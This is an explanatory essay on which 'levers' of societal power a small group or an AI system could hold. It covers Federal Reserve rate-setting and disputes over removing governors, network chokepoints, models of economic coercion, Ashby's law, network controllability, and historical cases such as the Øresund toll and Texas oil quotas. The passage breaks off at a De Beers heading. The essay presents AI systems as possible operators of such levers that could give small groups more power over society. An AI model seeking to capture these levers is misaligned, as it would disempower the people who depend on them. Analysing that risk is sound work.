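# Which levers of societal power can a small group or an AI system hold?

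## What is a low-dimensional lever of power?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets its shortest-term interest rate. In the United States, this is the Federal Reserve, or Fed, and the twelve voting members of its Federal Open Market Committee decide the rate. On 28 October 2026 they voted 10–2 to keep it between 3.75% and 4%, as Gioino reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026). The two dissenters wanted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point. If five colleagues had joined them, new mortgages, car loans and company bonds would probably have become slightly more expensive for about 340 million people, and for many borrowers abroad who owe dollars.

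Few other parts of a modern society work like this. Nobody can teach a country's children to read or harvest its wheat by changing a number. But some other large systems do respond to a few settings, such as who may use a payment network, how much electricity flows, who gets advanced chips, and which messages get delivered. A group far too small to run a society might still control one of these settings. AI companies are such groups, and AI systems may come to operate the settings themselves. The question is when control of a setting gives lasting power over the people who depend on it, rather than only a brief ability to cause trouble.

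### How one number moves an economy

Commercial banks keep deposits, called reserves, at the Fed, and the Fed pays interest on them. A bank that can earn, say, 3.9% overnight there without risk has no reason to lend to anyone else for much less. When the committee moves its target, the Fed also moves the rate on reserves, and other overnight rates follow almost at once. Rates on longer loans follow less closely. Someone who lends for two years gives up the chance to make about 730 consecutive overnight loans, so the interest rate on a two-year loan depends on where lenders expect the committee to set its target during that time, plus a margin for risk.

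The Federal Reserve's interest rate gets part of its force from law. The Federal Reserve Act gives the Fed its authority, and Americans must pay their taxes in the currency it issues. The rate's force also comes from the Fed's balance sheet. The Fed pays interest in dollars that it creates, so it cannot run out of them, and it can buy or sell bonds on a scale that no private bank could match. A private bank that announced an interest rate for the whole country would have to defend it with its own money, which would soon run out.

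The rest is trust, because what matters to a borrower is roughly the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus the inflation that people expect. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, according to Gioino's report. If people expected that to continue, a stated rate of 3.75% to 4% was a real rate of 0.05% to 0.3%, so borrowing was almost free. If they expected inflation to return to the Fed's 2% target, the same stated rate was a real rate of 1.75% to 2%. The committee can vote on the stated rate but not on what people expect. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed who used to work at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that expectations had been creeping up but had stayed surprisingly well anchored.

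### The fight over who sets it

Federal Reserve Board governors hold seven of the twelve votes on the Federal Open Market Committee, and presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks hold the other five. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a US president may remove them only "for cause", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) sets out. One term expires every two years, so a US president can fill two seats in a four-year term, plus any that are vacated early. Removing a governor would let the president fill another seat without waiting for a term to expire.

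President Donald Trump tried to remove a Federal Reserve governor on 25 August 2025, when he notified Lisa Cook of her immediate removal over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board. Cook denies the allegations and has argued that Trump's real aim was to force borrowing costs down. She sued and stayed in office while the case went through the courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could remain for the time being. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that courts can review such a removal, that a governor must first get notice and a chance to answer, and that the "for cause" protection is constitutional. The Court left open whether the allegations amount to cause.

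On the same day, the Court held in a companion case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. For now the Fed is the one exception. The majority based this exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks whose independence it took as evidence of what the country's founders wanted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The protection is also limited. A footnote in Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion says that nothing forbids Trump from "trying again" with proper notice, as Sherman noted in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The White House then set up a three-person committee of inquiry, which is staffed by Trump's own appointees and advisers and not led by a court. Cook was still in office in mid-November and had refused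 to attend the committee's December hearing, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair until May 2026, faced another kind of pressure, a criminal investigation connected with his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. The Justice Department closed the investigation in April, and on 2 October the attorney general said the department would not reopen it, as Brown reported in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* (2026). Powell's term as chair ended on schedule, but he took the unusual step of staying on as an ordinary governor. His term as governor lasts until January 2028, and by staying he kept a seat that Trump could otherwise have filled.

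Trump did get a new chair through the ordinary appointment process. The Senate confirmed his nominee, Kevin Warsh, on 13 May, and Warsh took office on 22 May, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*. On 16 September the committee under Warsh voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years. Mueller (2026), in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, described the vote as a break with the president who had appointed him.

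The chair changed, but the president still did not get the interest rate he wanted. One rate rise during high inflation is weak evidence that appointees will act independently. A president with seven loyal votes would have much more influence over rates than a president with one new chair. Congress could also amend the Act to remove the "for cause" protection altogether.

### Levers, and what it means to hold one

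In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They adapt the idea from the sociologist Max Weber. A lever is a setting, decision or supply that can give an actor such power because changing it alters what many other people can do.

Many levers act on an aggregate, which is a flow or total that many separate activities pass through, such as payments, electricity or data traffic. Others sit at a chokepoint, a point in a network or supply chain that users cannot easily go around. The two often coincide, but not always. Cash payments are a large aggregate with no chokepoint, because notes pass from hand to hand and there is no single place to stop them. The Suez Canal is an imperfect chokepoint. When a container ship blocked it for six days in March 2021, some vessels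 took the longer route around Africa.

A small actor is a person, committee, firm, faction or AI system that is tiny compared with the population its decisions affect. The Fed's committee is a clear example, with one voter for about every 28 million Americans.

Capture means gaining control of a lever that someone else held, or that nobody held. Capture can be legal or illegal. A president captures the interest rate whether he fills all seven seats on the Federal Reserve Board with the Senate's consent or fires members until he has a majority. To hold a lever is to keep control of it after others have noticed and have tried to take it back or go around it. This is a much weaker condition than Stead and Hobbs set for extreme concentration of power, which requires that a majority of people are severely disempowered and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the arrangement. A firm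 that keeps a lever for ten years against determined opposition has held it, even if it later loses it. Dependence, one of the routes to entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs list, also applies to ordinary levers. A society is dependent on a technology when it cannot function without it or has let the alternatives disappear.

### Three senses of "low-dimensional"

In mathematics, the dimension of a thing is, loosely, how many numbers it takes to specify it. The Fed's interest rate takes one, while a harvest takes a great many because each field has its own soil, seed, weather and right day for cutting. A lever of power can be called "low-dimensional" because it has few settings, because few people can work it, or because working it takes little local knowledge. The interest rate meets all three conditions, but other levers meet only some of them. A referendum has a single setting, yes or no,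 but it takes millions of people to move it. One harbour pilot can direct a ship's rudder and engine, but only after years of experience with that particular harbour.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. A single setting has very little variety, so it can be enough only if the goal is coarse or other people deal with the disturbances. Both are true in the Fed's case. The committee wants average inflation near 2% and does not mind whether bread or haircuts get more expensive, and it leaves each household and firm to decide which loan to put off.

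The economist Friedrich Hayek explained that second feature in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places, and is scattered among people who could never pass all of it to a planning office. Prices let people act on this knowledge without passing it on. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, each in the way that suits their own workshop, without needing to know why the price rose. An interest rate is also a price, so changing it draws on the local knowledge of millions of borrowers without anyone having to collect it.

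Hayek is an awkward source to cite here, because he argued against central direction and later wanted to end the state's monopoly on money. His objection still applies, since a lever that is easy to pull can be very hard to use well. A committee can change the interest rate with almost no local knowledge, but that doesn't mean it knows what the rate should be.

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials simplify what they govern so that they can count it, tax it and give orders about it. His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which made the timber easy to measure and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, but output fell by 20 to 30 percent in the second, by one estimate Scott quotes.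 Clearing the undergrowth and reducing the variety of species had damaged the soil and the organisms that kept it fertile, which the foresters' tables left out.

Scott's account of Soviet farming is more directly about power. Collective farms were poor at growing food, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions, but the farms did work as a way to take grain from the countryside. Moscow could decide how much grain to seize by setting a few figures, but it could not raise yields that way.

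Schools are similar. An education minister can change the school-leaving age, the budget or the exam syllabus from an office, and each of those is a lever. But whether a particular eight-year-old learns to read depends on a teacher noticing which letters the child mixes up, and the minister has no lever that controls that.

Denial means stopping or withholding a service or input, as governments did when they closed schools in spring 2020. Steering means making a system produce a particular outcome, such as pupils who can read. Denial usually requires fewer settings and less knowledge than steering, for reasons given in the next section.

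### Four tests for a lever

Four questions help to compare levers as different as a payment network and a chip factory. They are a way to organise the cases rather than an established theory, and they have no agreed weights or record of successful prediction. The Fed's interest rate shows how they work.

1. How few settings does the lever have? The interest rate has one that matters most, though the Fed adjusts several technical rates to keep the market in line with it.

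2. How few people can work it? Seven votes out of twelve decide. The staff who carry out the decision, and who could in principle refuse, are a separate matter that comes up again later.

3. How soon can users substitute something else? For Americans, not soon, because their wages, taxes and debts are all in dollars. It does happen where trust in a currency collapses: Ecuador gave up its own money for the US dollar in 2000.

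4. Who can take it back? Here the list is long. Presidents appoint governors and can try to remove them, the Senate can reject nominees, courts can reinstate a governor, and Congress can rewrite the law.

Judged by the first three questions, the interest rate looks like an ideal target for a small group. The last question is the obstacle, and the dispute over Cook's seat has been about that question.

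## Why is it easier to stop a system than to steer it, and when does stopping it give power?

Congress created the Federal Reserve to manage the country's money, but many other levers came about by accident as firms looked for cheaper ways to do business. SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between banks, began in the 1970s as a replacement for telex. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments came to use such services against each other.

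A network consists of nodes, such as banks or websites, and the links between them. A new node tends to link to a node that already has many links, because it can reach most of the others from there. Over time a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Hubs are hard to leave, even for a better service. Someone who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with everyone who stays, so a rival has to persuade many people to move at once.

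A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The government may also be able to deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In both cases it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies suited to the job.

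Their example of a government with jurisdiction but only some of the necessary institutions is the US and the internet. Most of the largest internet firms outside China were American, and US law let the National Security Agency demand records about foreigners from those firms and copy traffic in bulk. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency. But the US had few legal means of making the same firms cut off a foreign country, and it mostly didn't try. For bank messages, the US and the European Union together had the means to both monitor the messages and deny access to the network, and in 2012 they had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

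This is weaker evidence for the second condition than it first appears. Farrell and Newman themselves say that several US administrations also believed an open internet served American interests, so it is hard to tell whether they couldn't close it or didn't want to. Both cases are also mainly about one country. Farrell and Newman call them a "plausibility probe", which seems about right.

Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman see no single point of control in the oil market, which has many sellers and buyers, although much of the world's oil has to pass through a few narrow straits.

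Their theory is about states, but it can be adapted to companies. A company that owns a hub can turn a customer away without having jurisdiction, as long as its staff will carry out the decision and the government will allow it. The government can be the bigger obstacle, because a state with authority over the company can forbid one cut-off and order another.

### What the threat of a cut-off is worth

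Suppose a foreign bank earns $100 million a year with access to American financial services and would earn $70 million without it. US officials can demand anything that costs the bank less than $30 million a year, such as dropping a customer they dislike. The bank does better to refuse any demand that costs more. If the bank's own country then builds an alternative that would let the bank earn $90 million without American services, the most US officials can demand falls to $10 million.

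*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a model of the world economy in which a dominant country's power over a foreign firm is the difference between how well off the firm is with access to the country's supplies and how well off it is without access. The country can increase its power by making access more valuable or by making the firm worse off without it.

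In the model, the dominant country never cuts anyone off, because it never demands more than its targets will accept. Actually cutting a target off removes much of the power that the threat gave, because the target has already suffered the loss and its only remaining reason to obey is the hope of regaining access.

Someone who can stop something can also steer to a limited extent by threatening to stop it. The US officials don't need to know which accounts belong to the unwanted customer or how to close them, because the bank's staff know. As in Hayek's example of the price of tin, the people with the local knowledge make the adjustments. The officials do need to find out whether the bank obeyed, but a hub helps with that, since whoever can block payments there can often see them.

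### Why the last few per cent of a market matter so much

The size of the gap depends heavily on the dominant country's share of the supply and how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Let w be the dominant country's share of a buyer's spending on foreign supplies of something, such as financial services. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. If s is 6 and a supplier raises its price by 1% relative to its rivals, its sales fall by about 6% relative to theirs.

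When the dominant country withdraws, the price index of the buyer's foreign supplies rises. This index is the cost of getting the same use out of whatever foreign supplies remain. It rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1))

The formula follows from how Clayton and colleagues combine suppliers. The price index raised to the power 1 − s is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing the dominant supplier leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum, and raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − s) gives the factor above.

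Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for finance and 6 for goods and other services. With these values, the price index rises by the following factors:

| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Finance (s = 1.78) | Goods and other services (s = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 370 | 2.5 |

When a financial supplier's share drops from 95% to 85%, it loses about a tenth of its business, but the price rise it could cause by withdrawing shrinks by more than three-quarters. The rival that picks up the lost 10% gains little of that power, because its withdrawal would raise the price index by only about 14%. A country can therefore make itself much safer from coercion by keeping one modest alternative in business, without giving up the main supplier.

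The 370-fold rise in the price of foreign finance is best read as finance becoming unavailable, since most buyers would give up on it long before the price rose that far. The formula gives an infinite price at a share of 100%, and Clayton and colleagues accept that constant elasticities become unrealistic at such extremes. Their elasticity for finance, 1.78, is also uncertain. It blends an estimate of 1.6 for financial services with one of 2.2 for insurance. If the true elasticity were 3, the price at a 95% share would rise about 4.5-fold instead of 47-fold.

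### Domestic alternatives, and what the model leaves out

The 47-fold price rise is less damaging than it sounds because it applies only to foreign finance. In the average country in Clayton and colleagues' data for 2019, finance makes up 5% of spending on inputs, and only 17% of that finance comes from abroad. Their full formula also allows for firms switching to domestic banks, though it assumes that a domestic bank replaces a foreign bank less well than another foreign bank would.

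With those average shares, losing a supplier of 95% of foreign finance slightly more than doubles the overall price of finance. Firms' total costs rise by about 4% and their profits fall by about 16%. If the supplier provided only 85%, profits would fall by about 9%. (These are logarithmic percentages, which are slightly higher than ordinary ones when losses are large.) Profits are about a fifth of national income in the model, so the two losses equal roughly 3% and 2% of that income. Losses of this size would mean a serious recession in most countries, but they are far from a collapse.

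The estimated losses vary widely by country. If the United States withheld all its exports, firms in Mexico would lose about 14% of their profits and firms in China about 0.6%. If America's allies joined in, the loss in China would still be only about 4%. China, acting alone, could cost firms in Vietnam about 7% of their profits and firms in the United States about 1%. Large economies are hard to coerce in this way because they make most of what they use.

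Russia may show how fast this kind of power can shrink. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the share of its foreign financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93% to about 84% in one dataset. Russia also bought fewer foreign financial services overall. From those figures, Clayton and colleagues estimate that these countries' financial power over Russia roughly halved. But in another dataset the share barely changed, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

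The model covers what economists call the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but their country hasn't had time to build a new financial system. The damage could be much worse in the first days of a cut-off, before firms have adjusted. A hospital that loses electricity, for example, can't wait while firms find other suppliers. So we can learn little from the model about the brief ability to cause trouble, which can be large even where lasting power is small.

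The model also lets only the dominant country cut off exports, although real targets can often retaliate. A country that depends on a supplier for finance may itself be the supplier's main source of some mineral or component, so each side has to weigh what it would lose. The estimates above are therefore closer to a measure of exposure than a forecast of who would win a dispute. They also leave out some indirect dependence, such as the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam exports to the United States.

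### Why holding back can pay

Other countries can anticipate a threat and prepare for it. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, they set their policies first, knowing that the dominant country will later demand the whole gap. Because they would gain nothing from depending on it, each government bans its banks from using the dominant country's service and subsidises a domestic one, which leaves the dominant country with nobody to threaten. The general version of the model more realistically allows for partial withdrawal.

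Each departure also makes the shared service less useful to those who remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". It can leave every country worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others.

The dominant country can do better by committing in advance to take only a small part of what users earn. Other governments then let their banks come back, and both sides end up richer than under the ban. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is one reason powerful states create bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules bind those states too.

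The commitment works only if others believe it. A state can reassure them by signing a treaty or letting foreign firms sue in its courts, although it may later break its word. A company that can rewrite its terms of service next month will find it harder to reassure anyone.

A dominant country can also protect its position by selling its exports cheaply, so that foreign rivals never grow large enough to compete. Clayton and colleagues suggest this as a possible motive for China's manufacturing subsidies. A country that wants others to depend on it may prefer to lower its prices, whereas an ordinary monopolist would raise them.

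Farrell and Newman expected overuse to have much the same effect, and thought America's allies mattered most. Some of the hubs are in European countries, which could plausibly build others. Russia and China have stronger reasons to leave, but their departure would do less harm to the network.

### Why one switch can stop a system

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a simple explanation of why steering is hard, which he called the law of requisite variety. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

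Suppose a doctor has three drugs for twelve infections, and no drug has the same effect on any two infections. However the doctor assigns the drugs, at least one must treat four or more infections. It affects each of them differently, so the patients end up in at least four different conditions and can't all be healthy. With twelve drugs, they might all recover. In general, the number of different outcomes can't be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of available responses.

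The law assumes that no single response has the same effect on two different disturbances. Stopping a system breaks this assumption because one response produces the same outcome from every starting point. When a utility cuts the power to an office block without backup generators, the lights go out whatever the tenants were doing, and nobody at the utility needs to know who the tenants are. The utility has no similar single action that would make all the tenants finish their tax returns on time.

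Stopping a system is easier than steering it mostly because "off" is a single state that the system can reach from almost any other, while keeping it working the way someone wants usually requires a different correction for each thing that goes wrong.

### How many points of control does a network need?

Network scientists call a network controllable if outside inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time, a definition set out in *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019). The nodes that receive these inputs are called driver nodes. If a few driver nodes were enough to control a large network, a small group might be able to steer a society after all.

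In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to find the smallest number of drivers from a network's wiring, without knowing how strong the links are. In their model each node has a number, which could stand for a voltage or the strength of someone's opinion. A node's number changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the numbers at the nodes that link to that node, plus any outside input.

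*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review by Liu and Barabási, explains how to find which nodes need their own input to steer a network. The method is to choose as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. This set of links is called a maximum matching. Every node that no chosen link points to needs its own input.

In a chain where A links to B and B links to C, both links can be chosen. Only A has no chosen link pointing to it, so one driver is enough, because a push at A reaches B and then C. In a hub with links to three outer nodes, all three links start at the hub, so only one can be chosen. The hub and two of the outer nodes then each need an input, which makes three drivers for four nodes. The hub sends the same signal to all three outer nodes, so without other inputs their numbers can only move in fixed proportion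 to each other.

According to the summary in *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), the number of drivers a network needs depends mainly on how its links are distributed among the nodes. Dense networks with evenly spread links need few drivers. In both model and real networks, drivers tend not to be hubs, so in this model a hub is a poor place from which to steer a network, even though it is an excellent place from which to cut one.

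That last result depends on whether a hub must send the same signal along every link. A radio station sends one programme to all its listeners, but a bank can approve one payment and refuse the next. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) used a model in which each node can send a different signal along each outgoing link. In this model, the driver nodes across 38 real networks tended to have many outgoing links, the opposite of what Liu, Slotine and Barabási had found. Banks, platforms and cloud providers can treat customers individually, so in this respect the 2011 model fits them better.

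### Objections to counting drivers

Noah Cowan and colleagues objected within months, in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011). Real nodes also change on their own, as when an angry person calms down or a charged battery runs flat. Once the model includes this, a single input is enough to control essentially any real network, whatever its wiring. If the three outer nodes in the example settle down at different speeds, a carefully timed series of pushes can separate them.

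But a single input can require access to many points. In one proof by Cowan and colleagues, the input connects directly to every node in the network, which for a society would mean reaching everyone. They also conceded that the original count may be reasonable when someone wants to control a network faster than its nodes settle.

*Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) notes that if all the nodes settle at the same speed, the number of drivers needed is the same as if they didn't settle at all. So the same wiring diagram can need one driver or a great many, depending on an assumption about the nodes that nobody can check for a society.

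Even a controllable network may take an enormous amount of effort to control. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis, Barabási and colleagues (2015) measured this effort as control energy, the total over time of the squared inputs. If somebody drives every node, the energy needed for even the hardest change usually grows more slowly than the network does, but if they drive only one, it grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

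Between those extremes, the energy needed for the hardest change grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of nodes and D the number of drivers. If half the nodes are drivers, this is e², or about 7. If one in ten is a driver, it is about 22,000, and if one in a hundred is, it is a 44-digit number. These figures show only how the energy scales, but the last would be impractical in any units. When Yan and colleagues ran the model with a single driver on maps of real networks, including airline routes and phone calls between countries, the energies needed for different changes spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

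A network with D drivers still moves fairly easily in about D independent directions, but the effort needed rises steeply for the others.

All of this assumes linear dynamics, in which doubling an input doubles its effect, but panics and fashions are nonlinear. Researchers often replace a nonlinear system with a linear approximation. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) shows that such an approximation can't reliably give how many drivers a system needs. Its counterexample is a two-node system that one driver can't control, although the approximation implies that one is enough.

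### From networks to societies

The driver counts don't carry over to societies. Nobody knows the connections in a society in enough detail, and they change when someone tries to use them. People can notice that somebody is steering them, resent it and cut their links, which nodes in the models can't do. Most power-seekers also want much less than full control. A dictator wants obedience and tax revenue, and may not care about most people's everyday choices.

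A system is easier to move in some directions than in others. The Federal Reserve can make borrowing more expensive across the whole economy with one vote, because the economy moves easily in that direction. It can't use the same vote to make carmakers in Ohio borrow more and builders in Texas borrow less, because that would take more settings than it has. A small group with one lever should expect to move a society in one or two directions at most.

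A hub that can treat each user separately has many more options. A payment company with a million customers can make a million separate choices, but each choice is only whether to serve a customer or cut them off, and using these choices for anything subtler than punishment requires knowing a lot about each customer. In the past, that took a large staff. AI systems that can judge each case separately may give a small group more of the variety that Ashby's law requires.

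Threatening to cut off a target avoids part of the difficulty of steering it, because the target works out how to comply. Such threats work only when the target can do what the holder wants, the holder can check that it has, and complying would harm the target less than being cut off. A demand to close an account meets all three conditions, but a demand to make an economy grow fails the first, because a finance minister wouldn't learn how to do that from a threat.

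Keeping a system stopped also gets harder over time. A cut-off affects nearly everyone on the first day, but then some users buy generators, some carry cash, and others order through a relative's firm in a third country. Each workaround is a new disturbance, in Ashby's sense, that the original cut-off doesn't block. Whoever wants to keep the system stopped has to find and close each one separately, which takes the same local knowledge and variety of responses as steering.

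## Which small groups have held such levers, for how long, and what ended their hold?

If a stoppage gets harder to keep up as people find ways around it, the groups that hold a lever longest should be those that seldom use it to stop anything. Six well-known cases mostly fit that expectation, though nearly every one includes some detail that complicates it.

| Lever | Who decided | Years of control | Serious cut-offs | What ended the control |
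|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll on ships through the Øresund | The Danish king and a few ministers | About 428 (1429–1857) | A few, mostly in wartime | One user refused to pay, and the others bought Denmark out |
| Rough diamonds | The directors of De Beers | About 110 (1890–2000), with a weak spell before 1930 | None against the market as a whole | New mines sold elsewhere |
| Undersea telegraph cables | A few British company directors and officials | Nearly 60 (about 1870 to the late 1920s) | Germany, from 1914 | Radio and foreign cables |
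| Texas oil output | Three elected commissioners | 39 (1932–1972) | None | Spare capacity ran out |
| Rare earths | The Chinese government | About 25 so far | Japan, for about two months in 2010 | Nothing yet |
| Pipeline gas to Germany | The Russian government and Gazprom | 49 (1973–2022) | Germany, from August 2022 | The cut-off itself |

In the last two cases only the pressure was short, though people usually remember the holds themselves as short. Russia sold gas to Germany for half a century before it turned the gas off. So the length of a hold depends partly on whether the holder just has the lever or uses it fully.

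### The toll at Elsinore

The Øresund, or Sound, is the strait between Denmark and Sweden, less than three miles wide at Elsinore. For centuries most ships sailing between the North Sea and the Baltic passed through it, many carrying the timber, hemp and tar that western navies needed. *The Sound Toll at Elsinore* (Museum Tusculanum Press) dates the Danish toll there from 1429 to 1857. Fogdall (*Danish-American Diplomacy, 1776-1920*, 1921) thought the toll was at least a century older, because in 1328 a Danish king exempted a monastery from a toll in a neighbouring strait.

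At first each ship paid one gold coin. In return, according to Warner's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues*, the king kept warships in the Sound to deter pirates and provided lighthouses and sea marks. Later kings charged by cargo, at 1–2% of its value from 1567. To discourage captains from declaring a low value, the king kept the right to buy the cargo at the declared price.

*Sound Toll Registers Online*, by Veluwenkamp, Scheltjens and van der Woude, lists the routes that avoided the Sound, none of which was much good. The Great Belt, further west, was harder to sail, and Denmark charged the same toll there. The Little Belt was winding and had strong currents. Overland transport paid only for light and expensive goods. The long route around northern Norway to Archangel usually carried much less than a tenth of the Sound's traffic. A canal that opened in 1784 could take only small ships.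 A captain had little chance of slipping past the castle and the guard ship, but he could lie about his cargo. Between 1580 and 1618, when officials hardly checked, fraud on bulky goods such as grain may have reached 25 to 50 percent.

The toll provided up to two-thirds of the Danish state's income in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. This income made the king less dependent on his own nobles, which may have been the toll's largest political effect. The toll gave him much less influence over the countries that paid it.

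Denmark's Christian IV raised the dues sharply in the 1630s, and Sweden gave them as one of its reasons for going to war in 1643. Denmark lost, and in 1645 it had to exempt Swedish ships and agree to a fixed schedule of rates with the Dutch. Complaints seem to have died down once other countries paid on the same basis, and Fogdall found few in the eighteenth century.

Denmark then lost one side of the strait. In 1658 it had to give Sweden the province of Scania, on the eastern shore, and later that year a Swedish army besieged Copenhagen. The Dutch sent 35 ships to relieve the city. About half the ships passing Elsinore earlier in the century had been Dutch, which made the Dutch the toll's biggest payers, but they much preferred a weak Danish king with fixed tolls to a Swedish king who might control both shores and close the strait. Ships went on paying for another two centuries, at least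 partly because of the Dutch fleet. *God alone knows why they still paid up* (2017) examines the toll after 1658.

### How one small customer ended it

The United States hardly used the Sound. Senator Thomas Benton calculated from 1850 figures that American trade there was about one two-hundredth of Europe's. But Americans had never benefited from the old Danish patrols against pirates and had signed none of the European treaties that recognised the toll. In 1843 Secretary of State Abel Upshur said that Denmark had "not even such right as the power to enforce it would give". In 1855 the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Denmark and stop paying the toll.

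Denmark couldn't quietly exempt the Americans, because its treaties promised other countries equally good treatment and it would have had to exempt them too. This rule had prevented disputes among the payers for two hundred years, but now it meant that a single refusal to pay threatened the whole income. Denmark invited the trading powers to Copenhagen to negotiate a buyout.

Danish officials put the average yearly receipts at about 2.25 million rixdollars. Twenty-five years of receipts would have been 56.2 million, but Denmark offered to settle for 35 million, or between fifteen and sixteen years' income. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, fifteen powers shared a bill of 30,476,325 rixdollars, of which Britain paid about a third, or £1,125,206. The United States made a separate treaty and paid $393,000.

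The British government argued for paying to end the toll because it cost Britain far more than Denmark received. British ships paid Denmark some £70,000 a year, but agents' fees and the time ships spent at anchor in an exposed roadstead raised the total burden to between £200,000 and £300,000. At that rate, Britain would get its money back in four to six years. The Chancellor of the Exchequer also explained that Britain had been in no hurry until Russia accepted the terms. After that, British ships faced paying a toll that their competitors did not.

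From 1838 Denmark also taxed goods that crossed the country by land, which made it less attractive to unload on one coast and reload on the other. British merchants believed the tax was meant to protect the toll from newer competition, but Danish ministers denied this. Britain insisted that Denmark cut the tax by four-fifths as part of the deal, and the demand caused a crisis in the Danish cabinet.

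### Three Texans and the price of oil

The Texas Railroad Commission has three elected members. Texas set it up in 1891 to regulate railways and later gave it authority over oil. In October 1930 drillers found the East Texas field. Its output cut the price of oil from $1.10 a barrel to 10 cents, according to the commission's *Railroad Commission Milestones*. Under the law at the time, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Each owner therefore pumped as fast as possible, which drove down the price and damaged the field. In November 1932 the state legislature let the commission limit production to what the market would buy.

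Each month the Texas Railroad Commission forecast how much oil customers would want at the current price. It subtracted the supply it didn't control and divided the remainder among Texas wells, usually by setting the number of days each could produce (Hamilton 2010, *Historical Oil Shocks*). Time magazine described a meeting in an Austin hotel ballroom in the autumn of 1953. After 16 minutes the chairman, Ernest Thompson, told 120 oil company lawyers that wells could run for 17 days in November. Time also reported that in 1958 the commission cut the figure for March to nine days at the request of the state's independent producers.

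Texas produced 40% of American crude oil between 1935 and 1960, and sellers around the world quoted their prices relative to oil in the Gulf of Mexico. The state's production limit was about as simple as a lever gets, because the three members of the Texas Railroad Commission set a single number in a quarter of an hour. But the limit would have had little effect without other people's help, since each producer could gain by exceeding its share while the rest obeyed. In 1931 the governor sent troops into the East Texas field, and in 1935 a federal law banned interstate shipments of oil produced above the limits. The commission's staff grew from 69 in 1930 to 566 in 1939.

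The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* describes how Thompson and his colleagues on the Railroad Commission also won over small producers with generous exceptions to the rules. The exceptions led to thousands of barely profitable wells, which raised costs and made Texas oil less able to compete with imports. According to the same history, the Railroad Commission's fame outgrew its real influence, and much of the myth came from Thompson's talent for publicity. That seems fair, since the commissioners mostly adjusted output to support an existing price, and the big price changes of the period tended to follow wars, strikes and other disruptions elsewhere.

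Still, the wells they kept idle mattered a good deal. When the Suez crisis of 1956 removed about a tenth of the world's oil production, American exports rose by a third of a million barrels a day within weeks. World production had recovered by February 1957. The Texas Observer (2008) credits American spare capacity with reducing the threat of an Arab embargo in 1956 and again in 1967.

On 16 March 1972 the three commissioners set the next month's production limit at 100 percent, because demand had caught up and Texas had no spare production left to hold back. They kept all their legal powers, but they could no longer flood the market to punish a rival or make up for a shortage that someone else had caused. Arab producers announced an embargo in October 1973, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months.

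### De Beers and the diamond trade

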